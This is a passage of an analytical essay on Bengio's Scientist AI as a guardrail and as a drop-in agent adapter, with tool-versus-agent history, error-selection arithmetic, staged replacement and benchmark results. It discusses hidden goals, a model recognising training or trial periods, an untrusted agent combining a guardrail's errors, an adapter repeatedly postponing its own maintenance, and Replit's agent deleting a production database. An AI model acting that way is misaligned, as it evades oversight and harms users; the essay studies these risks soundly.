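
To define the two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far each one is from *P*ₙ. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution that training starts from. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Hypothetically, if *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

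The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

The argument for *R*_shell is that a serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to pass 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

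However, this depends heavily on the errors being independent. A single false assumption, such as that flattery never harms anybody, could produce all 10,000 errors at once, and the share might then be close to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors across many outputs tend to move a predictor into a different loss band, but the predictor would still count in its new band, because *R*_shell is the largest share in any band. Their better argument is that the training objective penalises such errors, so a well-trained predictor should be unlikely to keep them. This argument is about accuracy, and it depends on training bringing the predictor close enough to *P*ₙ on questions about harm.

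*C*_bad should be small because of consequence invariance. Nothing in the training signal points towards harmful predictors, so training could favour them only if they happened to share some feature with accurate ones. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that this effect is limited. Researchers cannot compute either number directly, but they could look for dangerous predictors in a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, though finding none would not confirm it.

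The theorem also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset to steer the posterior towards harm, and that even a perfect copy of the target, *P*ₙ, would stay within *A*_safe behind the guardrail. For readers who doubt the claim about *C*_bad, the paper offers a simpler fallback. With enough computing power the predictor approaches *P*ₙ, so if *P*ₙ is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor will be too. This result covers only the end point of an ideal training run, whereas the theorem covers every step leading up to it.

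The theorem is about one danger, a predictor that acquires hidden goals of its own. Several other dangers that matter at a returns desk are outside it:

| Outside the bound | Possible case at the returns desk |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power | A new kind of refund fraud that appears nowhere in the data |
| Deliberate misuse | A manager who sets the goal of refusing valid refunds |
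| Adversarial questions and prompt injection | An email written to make a fraud look harmless |
| Several predictors that interact | A supplier's predictor bargaining with the wholesaler's |
| Agentic scaffolds built on the predictor | The adapter itself |

The last row is the most important for the gateway idea. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only the predictor, not the adapter. The argument for a small *R*_shell also relies on the predictor having to coordinate its own errors, but an untrusted agent that proposes the actions can do this instead, by searching for the predictor's ordinary mistakes and combining them. So the theorem offers the least support for the version of the adapter that is easiest to install, in which the old agent still proposes every action.

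### From guardrail to agent

Bengio thinks a stronger result is possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which host Rob Wiblin's summary dates to 16 April 2026, he said that the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. It would start by estimating, as in step 3 of the adapter, the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A system that estimates this for every available action already has a policy, a rule for deciding what to do.

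Unlike the adapter, Bengio's plan uses one neural network both to propose actions and to estimate their harm, and developers would train it for both jobs together. They could then keep the proposing part from optimising too hard where the harm estimates are uncertain, which nobody can do with an agent from another company. Bengio said the same kind of mathematics shows that an agent built this way would have an exponentially small probability of reaching a goal that is both harmful and difficult, where "difficult" means that a neural network with random weights could achieve it only by incredible luck.

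He had not published this argument at the time. The July paper does not contain it and leaves safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, also says the argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and describes agentic extensions as current research. Searches of preprints, the web and news reports found no later paper that proves the claim. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, one of the most recent press accounts, still presents Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems.

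The claim is plausible as a research direction, since joint training removes the opponent that makes the adversarial case hard. But the published proof assumes that no signal rewards consequences, and an agent has to choose its actions for their consequences. A proof for the agent would have to show that this choice can stay in the explicit part of the system without influencing how the network learns. Until Bengio or somebody else publishes such a proof, a company that installed the adapter would be relying on its own tests.

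### Reusing models, data and training methods

A gateway can also help the companies that build the new technology. Bengio's proposal is designed to let AI developers keep most of what they already use. In the interview, he said Scientist AI needs the same large neural networks and the same basic training method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. Only the training objective and the data format would change. Other companies' improvements to the memory or efficiency of their networks would carry over. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the new format loses none of the information a language model needs, so a predictor trained with the same data and computing power should be able to match a language model. They have not yet shown this in practice.

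The data can come from the same documents, but somebody has to convert them into communication acts and facts. The paper sets out what this conversion must achieve but does not supply a finished program for it. Such a program would itself be a converter, and a mistake in it could matter more than one in the adapter, because a false claim recorded as a fact would affect everything the predictor learned from it. The paper proposes handling occasional errors with data checks and more frequent abstention.

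Records of what agents have done are useful too. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding results, often needs fresh attempts by the system being trained. Bengio said a predictor can learn from anybody's attempts, because it only has to work out what followed from each action. The wholesaler's logs would therefore be valuable, since they contain years of refunds, letters and courier bookings, together with what happened afterwards, and describe exactly the tools the predictor would have to use. Part of the agent's installed base would then help train its replacement. However, the logs would contain little information about actions that the agent and the clerks never tried.

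Training a large predictor from scratch would still be expensive. Wiblin suggested in the interview that using one as a monitor would roughly double computing costs, because a developer would have to build two equally capable models. Bengio broadly agreed. He thought that a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but that the agentic version would need about as much as the leading models. LawZero cannot pay for that alone, even with the 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

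The cheaper way is to fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training with the new objective and the converted data. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so LawZero or a small vendor could start with one of those. Bengio would prefer one that has had no reinforcement learning yet, but he says that fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantees. The argument for a small *R*_shell starts from random networks, and a random network is very unlikely to contain a coordinated plan by chance. A model that has already learned to imitate people may contain hidden goals before the new training starts, and the theorem doesn't show that the new training would remove them.

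Bengio thinks such a model would probably be fine anyway, and wants to test this by measuring deception at several points during fine-tuning. LawZero also plans to train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Measuring whether a model has kept its abilities is already difficult. In LawZero's experiments, most open-weight models did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to those tests, in which case a lower score might not mean a real loss of ability.

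Cost will probably push vendors towards fine-tuned predictors first. The wholesaler would have trouble telling the two kinds of predictor apart, because both would return probabilities to the same adapter and produce the same tool calls. An adapter is useful because it hides the differences between the systems behind it, but here it would also hide whether the safety argument applies. The wholesaler would have to ask the vendor how it had trained the predictor and find some way to check the answer.

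## Whether the converted predictor becomes an agent

At the returns desk, the adapter uses the predictor to estimate how likely each candidate tool call is to settle the return, runs the most likely one, and repeats the process when the result comes back. The adapter and the predictor together are an agent because they select actions to achieve a goal, even though the developers trained the predictor only to estimate probabilities. The conversion that makes the predictor useful to the wholesaler may therefore remove the reason for preferring it to an agent.

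A test in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues points the same way. They concede that it is hard to be sure of an intention, but say that one recognisable sign of it is that a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The adapter would reliably find the right order and refund the right amount to the right card, which random calls to the wholesaler's forty tools would almost never do.

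In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which is not. A commenter called Raymond D objected that he could easily train a classifier that only grades chess moves by quality. It would become a player once somebody treated its outputs as moves, without any change inside the model.

It is hard to deny, then, that the converted system is an agent, but it could still be less dangerous than the agent it replaces.

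### Karnofsky's tool and the last line of the loop

This argument is older than language-model agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His main example, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, and thought very general AI would probably work the same way.

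He also wrote a short sketch of how a general tool might choose its answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, reproduces it as a few lines of code, which come to this:

1. Work out from the user's request what counts as a good outcome.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, along with the predictions about it.

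Karnofsky's agent has the same first three steps and then executes the action. The adapter is close to this agent, with a guardrail that removes some actions before the ranking. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers could keep calculation and execution apart, but if they are separate steps, anyone who can edit the code can also join them.

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that even the version that only reports would be hard to make safe. No program can examine every possible action, so its answer depends partly on which plans its search finds easily. People may also be unable to check the answer. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, they would have to take the prediction on faith. In another example, which he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only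 gives advice, but it chooses the advice for its effect on him. It tells him that he will almost certainly die of the disease soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) argues that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safe. Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the supervisor. Gwern also describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. They at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

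The other part of the argument is that agents should be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to compute should learn more from the same resources. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar argument to Bengio's design. It says that finding the correct causal model of the world requires either causal assumptions or actions in addition to data, so a system that never acts will fall behind those that explore. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The poster answered that such a system could only index what people already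 know.

The criticism seems too strong, because a fixed dataset can contain the results of other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold run searches and simulations for the predictor. The criticism matters more at the returns desk, where the logs mostly record what the clerks and the agent chose to do and may omit their reasons. The wholesaler might have to refund some randomly chosen strangers without a photograph to learn what happens when it does. Somebody would have to choose the experiments, and a company in a hurry might give that job to the adapter too.

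It takes little code to turn a language model that answers questions into a program that acts. Two small open-source programs that did this, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, became famous within weeks in the spring of 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted a language model for the next step, carried it out, recorded the result and prompted the model again. BabyAGI used one prompt to carry out a task, another to create new tasks from the result and a third to put the task list in order. Its first public version had fewer than 200 lines of code.

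Both programs often repeated the same steps and finished little. The models they called were also not pure predictors, because their developer had already trained them to follow instructions. An answer in the forum thread *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* called both camps "fairly wrong", since AI had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". That judgment is now out of date, because models have become much better agents. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, rewarding them when the loop succeeded.

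Scientist AI could become an agent in the same way. The adapter would record which of its choices had worked, and training the predictor to make more such choices would be an obvious way to improve the product. This training would break consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding the predictor for results.

Agency can also enter through the content of a prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats language models as predictors of what text would exist under stated conditions. A user might get good research by describing a situation in which somebody had done it. But if the request goes far beyond human ability, the most likely author of the text is a powerful AI, and the model may predict what that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate its readers. It is therefore safer for the wholesaler to generate candidates by predicting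 what an experienced clerk would do than what a perfect negotiator would do. Scientist AI has some further protection because the adapter then checks separately whether each candidate would be harmful, which does not involve predicting what anybody would write.

### Goals in code and goals in weights

Bengio accepts part of the objection. He told Wiblin that his talks had focused on predictors without goals and that, given the demand for agents, he could have explained better how the two fit together. The answer in the 2026 paper is that a system can act while its predictor remains non-agentic, if the agency is in explicit code that people have audited. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with current assistants. Training a model to please people makes it, in effect, care about the consequences of its outputs, which can produce goals that nobody intended.

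Engineers can read, change and delete the adapter's goal, whereas the developers of an agent with hidden goals may not know what to delete. The adapter stops when the scaffold stops calling it, and the predictor underneath has no preference about whether that happens. Engineers could also ask an honest predictor about the adapter's behaviour, for instance whether it is likely to mislead customers over the next month. An agent's answer to the same question is less useful, because the agent may have a reason to lie.

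An explicit goal can still produce some of the behaviour that worries Bengio. Suppose one of the forty tools can postpone maintenance of the adapter's server. A predictor with no hidden goals might correctly estimate that a return is more likely to be settled today if the maintenance waits. The adapter would then postpone it, and do so again the next day, which looks like self-preservation even though the system has no goal of surviving.

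In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that training is unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by accident. That argument doesn't apply to the maintenance problem, because somebody wrote the adapter on purpose. The wholesaler could withhold the tool or define interference with maintenance as a harm. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include a broader version of that definition, which covers any action that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. If the wholesaler thought of this in advance, the predictor's honesty would make the rule fairly easy to enforce.

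*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar worry that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent to do it. At the returns desk, this would matter only if a tool let the adapter run new programs or hire outside services, so the choice of tools limits the danger as much as the choice of goal does.

### Who sets the goal

The wholesaler's engineers tell the adapter to prefer actions likely to settle the return safely and within the rules, but they don't define "settle" for every case. The predictor interprets the word, and whoever proposes the candidate actions decides which ways of settling a return the adapter will consider. If the predictor counts a return as settled when a customer gives up after five polite requests for more photographs, an adapter that compares enough letters may find the ones that make customers give up.

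Bengio and colleagues recognise the difficulty in the case of harm. They say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reasonable for a predictor that answers a researcher's questions. The adapter, though, ranks actions by a goal and runs the best one that the guardrail allows, so any gap in the definition of harm can let through harmful actions that score highly. The wholesaler can reduce the optimisation pressure by accepting the first action that is good enough, though its returns desk would then settle slightly fewer cases.

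An explicit goal is also easy to change for the worse. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". At the wholesaler, a manager could change one line so that the adapter favours actions that avoid paying. Auditors could find that change much more easily than a goal in a model's weights, provided that somebody keeps and reads a record of changes.

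### Whether people can inspect a long plan

The adapter's code may fit on a page, but it doesn't contain the adapter's plans. Similarly, a chess program can follow a one-line rule, such as "play the move with the highest score", and reading that rule reveals almost nothing about how the program will play.

Bengio and colleagues consider the predictor safer because it keeps no state between queries, and many deceptive strategies need memory. The scaffold restores some of that memory because each request at the returns desk includes the history of everything done so far. A ten-step plan might exist only in the predictor's forecasts of what the adapter will do next, without any engineer having seen it.

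The wholesaler could make the plans visible by having the adapter query the predictor, before each action, for the actions likely to follow. The adapter would store the answer and stop if the case later departed from it. The Explainer's statements could also reveal plans. Bengio and colleagues expect an agentic explanation to appear among those statements, where people can audit it, if the model represents the explanation and can put it into words. They admit that some of what the model represents may never be expressed in language.

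Shorter plans are easier to check than longer, better-documented ones. If the adapter selects actions only by whether they will help settle a product return by this evening, it is less likely to choose actions that prepare for next month. It will also miss some useful long-term actions, such as warning a supplier about a faulty batch. That loss looks small for refunds, but in a job such as managing a research project, most of the value may lie in the long plan, which weakens the argument for explicit agency.

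### How choosing the best action selects errors

Even without an untrusted agent to search for the predictor's mistakes, the adapter can find them just by choosing the highest score.

Suppose the adapter compares several letters, each with a 50 per cent chance of settling the case. The predictor's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest-rated of three letters will appear to have a 54 per cent chance, the highest-rated of 20 a 59 per cent chance, and the highest-rated of 500 a 65 per cent chance. The true chance is 50 per cent whichever letter the adapter sends. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

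An exact Bayesian posterior with a sound prior would not have this problem, because its estimates would already account for the possibility that an option looks unusually good partly by luck. The problem comes from the trained predictor's errors in approximating that posterior. These errors shrink as the predictor becomes more accurate, but a longer list of candidates makes it more likely that the chosen option is one the predictor overrates.

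A single error by the guardrail can be enough to cause harm. If 500 candidate actions are harmful and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly cleared, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). On average, five get through.

The adapter runs a cleared candidate only if it ranks first. If 500 safe candidates also pass and harmful actions score no better than safe ones, the top-ranked candidate will be harmful only about one time in a hundred. But harmful shortcuts often score well. In the earlier example, the refund to a bank account named in an email had the best chance of closing the case. If harmful actions usually outrank safe ones, the adapter will choose a harmful one nearly every time it is given such a list.

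The chance of at least one wrong clearance changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Harmful candidates and errors | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 500, independent errors of 1% | 99% |
| 10, independent errors of 1% | 10% |
| 500, abstention catches nine in ten wrong clearances | 39% |
| 500 in 20 groups, with each group sharing one error | 18% |
| 500, all sharing one error | 1% |
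| 500, each needing three independent wrong clearances | 0.05% |

Limiting the number of candidates lowers the risk in each decision, but fifty decisions with ten harmful candidates each bring the total back to 500 harmful candidates. To keep the chance of clearing any of them below 1 per cent, the predictor could wrongly clear no more than about one in 50,000.

Bengio's remedy of rejecting questions whose answers are unreliable helps here too. If abstention caught 99 in 100 wrong clearances, the 39 per cent in the table would fall to about 5 per cent. The remaining errors would be those the predictor made with high confidence, and the adapter would choose among these. Clerks would also have to handle the safe cases on which the predictor abstained.

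Correlated errors may be worse in practice than they look in the table. If a single false belief causes every error, the guardrail probably stops all 500 candidates. But in the one case in a hundred where the predictor has that belief, it clears all of them, and it will do so again at the next return. A second predictor trained on the same data may share the belief, so checking with it would add little. One advantage of shared errors is that a tester who finds one example may have found the whole group.

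If the guardrail's errors are independent, the 10,000 wrong clearances in the mental-health example are extremely unlikely, but a search through 500 single-step harms will almost certainly find one that the guardrail wrongly clears. The wholesaler can make more of its own risks depend on many errors rather than one. For example, if each call's payout is capped at 200 euros, a large fraud has to pass the guardrail several times. This would not help if one false belief, such as that a certain supplier is always honest, led the guardrail to clear every step.

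### Advice, veto and full choice

The wholesaler could use the predictor to advise clerks, to veto an agent's actions, or to choose actions through the adapter. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree, and that their design pursues intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. If the predictor is equally capable in all three uses, they differ in how far they restore its affordances and goal-directedness.

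| | Advice only | Veto | Full action choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action | A clerk | The old agent, among actions that pass | The adapter |
| What the predictor's answer can do directly | Appear on a screen | Block a tool call | Decide which tool call runs |
| Goal written in the code | None | Avoid a stated harm | Settle the return and avoid a stated harm |
| How its errors get selected | Clerks follow the most attractive advice | The agent tries other versions | The ranking favours overrated actions |
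| Agency added by the conversion | Little, while clerks really decide | Little, but the old agent remains | Most of what an agent has |

Advice restores the least agency, provided the predictor returns only probabilities and the clerk decides what to do. It restores more if the screen lists actions with the best at the top. Gwern observes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. If clerks accept 199 out of 200 recommendations without reading them, the system is effectively choosing the actions, and the clerks mainly add delay. The wholesaler could measure how carefully clerks check by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and counting how many of them notice.

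A predictor used to veto an agent's actions only has to estimate harm. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares the monitor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoner is. The code that applies the veto has no positive goal and uses the same threshold for every action, so the predictor has little power to steer. But the old agent still has whatever goals it learned in training, and a company that chooses this arrangement for safety has not yet replaced that agent.

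Full action choice removes the old agent if the candidates come from somewhere else, but it also restores the most agency. Even the rules that Bengio and colleagues set for tool use do not allow it. They accept a tool call only if it reduces the predictor's error on the current question, and any learned component that selects tool calls must have better prediction as its measure of success. Looking up an order to estimate whether a claim is true would qualify, but paying a refund would not, because its purpose is to change something in the world. The framework would therefore permit only those of the wholesaler's forty tools that read data, although the main reason to have an agent is to use the tools that write it.

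## Replacing an agent's parts one at a time: stages and experiments

A company could also use advice, veto and full choice as stages, giving the predictor a little more authority at each one. The wholesaler might try this first on another of its agents, which maintains the order software. That agent reads fault reports, edits the code, runs the tests and merges the repair into the version customers use. Software maintenance is an easier place to start than the returns desk because programmers can try a repair on a copy of the system before anyone depends on it, but they can't try out a refund that way.

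### Five stages for a maintenance agent

Suppose a fault report arrives saying that the system charges some customers twice for delivery. The predictor's part in the repair would grow as follows:

1. Advice: the agent writes a repair as before. The predictor estimates the probability that it will work without breaking anything else, and a programmer reads the estimate before approving the merge.
2. Veto: the scaffold asks the predictor how likely the repair is to cause harm. It blocks the merge if the answer is above the threshold and sends the case to a programmer.
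3. Ranking: the agent writes several repairs, the predictor puts them in order, and the agent picks one from the top of the list.
4. Choice: the adapter merges the highest-ranked repair that passes the guardrail. The agent now only makes proposals.
5. Removal: something else writes the candidate repairs, and the wholesaler cancels its contract for the old agent.

Bengio and colleagues let the code around the predictor "veto or rank" outputs on safety grounds. That covers the second stage, and the third if the ranking puts the safest repair first. Their safety argument does not extend to ranking repairs by how well they will do the job.

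The step from choice to removal may be the hardest, because someone or something else has to write the repairs. An ordinary program could write some of them. If the double charge first appeared yesterday, the program could list the last twenty code changes and propose undoing each one. If an outdated software library is to blame, it could list the newer versions. No such list exists for a new feature or an obscure fault, so the old agent would probably keep writing those repairs long after it had stopped choosing between them.

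### Routing work to the new system

Software engineers have a standard way to replace a large system gradually, called the strangler fig pattern. In *Strangler Fig*, Fowler (2024) says he took the name from a vine he saw in Queensland, which starts high in a host tree, grows down until it has its own roots, and may outlive the tree. In his experience, most attempts to replace a serious system all at once fail. They take too long, nobody knows exactly what the old system does, and the engineers waste effort copying behaviour that nobody wants.

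Microsoft's *Strangler Fig pattern* describes the procedure. Engineers put a small program called a façade between the users and the old system, and at first it passes nearly every request to the old system. The engineers then build one function in the new system and change the façade to send requests for that function there. Users keep the same interface throughout. When the old system no longer handles any requests, the engineers shut it down. They usually remove the façade too, but they can keep it for clients that still need the old interface, as the wholesaler would have to do for any tools written for its agent.

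The pattern divides the work by function and the five stages divide it by authority, and a company can combine the two. The wholesaler's adapter might already choose library upgrades but only advise on changes to the payment database. A settings file could record these permissions. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI’s Pace of Change*, by a group of practising software architects, includes such a file for a code-review agent, which may read the code, comment on a proposed change and run a scan, but may not merge anything or read passwords. Engineers review each change to the file and keep the old versions, so they can expand or reduce the predictor's authority by editing a few lines.

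A step is reversible if the old system still runs, the façade can send work back to it, and both systems can read the current data. The last condition takes the most work. In Microsoft's database example, the new system writes every change to both the old database and the new one but at first reads only from the old one, so engineers can check that the two match. The maintenance adapter would similarly have to record its attempted repairs in a form the old agent could read.

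Sending work back to the old agent does not undo what the new system has already done. InfoQ describes a July 2025 accident in which Replit's agent wiped a production database during a freeze on changes, affecting records for 1,196 companies. Changing a settings file could have removed the agent's permissions afterwards, but could not have restored the data. The wholesaler should therefore leave irreversible actions until last, even if the predictor seems good at judging them.

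The pattern also depends on the old system being safe to keep for a long time. Microsoft advises against it when a company needs to retire the original quickly. This is awkward for a plan meant to replace agents because they might be dangerous. If Bengio is right about the risk, the old agent is most dangerous when it is most capable, and a gradual replacement keeps it running for years.

### Deciding when to move on

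Before the first stage, the wholesaler could have the predictor record its estimates without showing them to anyone, and later compare them with what happened. About nine in ten of the repairs that it gives a 90 per cent chance of working should work.

Ruling out rare harms takes far more cases. If none of *n* independent repairs is harmful, the wholesaler can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless repairs, or 60 weeks at 50 repairs a week. Those repairs would also come from the old agent, and the adapter may later choose different ones. Once the veto begins, blocked repairs will have no outcomes to learn from unless programmers run them on an isolated copy of the system.

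Hidden estimates are also the fairest way to compare two predictors, because an estimate that nobody sees cannot influence events. If programmers saw the estimates and abandoned repairs that were rated unlikely to succeed, those repairs would fail and the low estimates would look accurate. Strictly speaking, though, consequence invariance rules out using even these results to choose between versions.

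False alarms could hold up the veto stage. Suppose one of the week's 50 repairs is harmful, and the guardrail catches 90 per cent of harmful repairs but also blocks 5 per cent of good ones. In an average week it stops 0.9 harmful repairs and about 2.5 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its blocks are mistakes. Programmers who see this may start overriding it. InfoQ warns that the people who run such checks can become "the team that says no", and that reputation would be unlikely to encourage anyone to give the predictor more authority.

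### Experiments with separate parts

Ranking has the best evidence. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained one model to repair Python programs and another to read a recorded attempt and estimate the probability that it had succeeded. They tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real fault reports in which a repair must pass tests that the agent cannot see. The agent solved 20.6 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 32.0 per cent when it made sixteen attempts and the second model picked the one it rated highest. At least one of the sixteen attempts was right for 42.8 per cent of the faults, so the ranking achieved about half the gain that perfect ranking would have.

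*R2E-Gym* (Jain et al., 2025) compared a model of this kind with a method that writes new tests and runs them on each attempt. The paper's agent solved 34.4 per cent of the same faults in one try. Using either method to choose between attempts raised this to about 42 or 43 per cent, where it levelled off, and using both raised it to 51 per cent. The model's estimates often depended on the style of an attempt, which has little to do with whether the repair works. A predictor would therefore probably do better if the adapter ran the tests first and entered the results as facts.

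These estimating models are fairly close to a non-agentic predictor, because their developers trained them on records labelled as successes or failures and did not reward them for the effects of their answers. But Pan and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and in both studies an agent wrote all the repairs. The experiments support the ranking stage, and perhaps the choice stage, but not removal.

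Other researchers have had models predict the results of possible actions before an agent takes one. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose several clicks on a web page, describe what each would lead to, and score the descriptions. Success on a set of browsing tasks rose from about 18 to about 24 per cent. An agent that tried the clicks and then went back did slightly better, at about 26 per cent, but some clicks, such as one that places an order, can't be undone. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained as an assistant, carried out all of these steps, so the gain does not show that a pure predictor would be enough.

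*Web Agents with World Models* (2025), by Chae and colleagues, separates the parts better. They trained a small predictor only on records of how pages had changed after an action, and did not change the agent that proposed actions. With GPT-4o as the agent, adding the predictor raised success on a similar test from about 13 to about 17 per cent, even though the predictor had not been trained to act. However, the agents in both studies were weak by current standards, and a stronger agent may already make such predictions for itself.

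Planning and carrying out the plan can be separated too. In 2024 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, had one model describe a change to a program and another write the edits. On 133 short exercises, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 79.7 per cent alone and 85 per cent when either of two other models wrote the edits. The difference is seven exercises, so it could be partly luck. The editing model seems to have been easy to swap, but the planner made the decisions, and OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning.

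LawZero appears not to have reported any tests of its predictor or guardrail yet. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA has donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI, so results may follow. One experiment on LawZero's research page, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, is relevant to staged replacement. They disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models while the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified the correct sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might recognise that it is in training. If a predictor built from such a model could also recognise a trial period, its good behaviour during the trial would be weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

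### The same model in two harnesses

Recent evidence on how a model fits the code around it comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model in two harnesses, or scaffolds. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and compaction shortens the history when it gets too long.

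| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of effort, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also saved money, as the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 and the 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098.

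OpenAI had found the likely reason in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features, so Sol had little practice working without them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

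This does not seem to be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent.

The predictor may do poorly in the wholesaler's trial only because the maintenance scaffold drops information that the predictor needs. The wholesaler may then abandon a replacement that would have worked, so the adapter's designers should test several ways of presenting the same case before they judge the predictor.

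The features that helped Astra would not help Scientist AI in the same way, because Scientist AI's predictor keeps no state between questions. It would have to rely on a written history, much like the notes in the Standard harness. People could read that history, whereas ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. A scaffold that depends on one company's hidden reasoning would also be harder to reuse with any other decision core. In the economic models, such a scaffold would lower *q*, the share of existing connections that survives conversion. Even visible notes can be hard to follow, though, and Astra wrote some of its notes in a shorthand it made up for the games.

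The comparison cannot show that a company can replace an agent's decision core, because the two harnesses differed only in memory and used the same core, which OpenAI had trained to act. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. A maintenance agent has to deal with vague fault reports and colleagues who change the same code.

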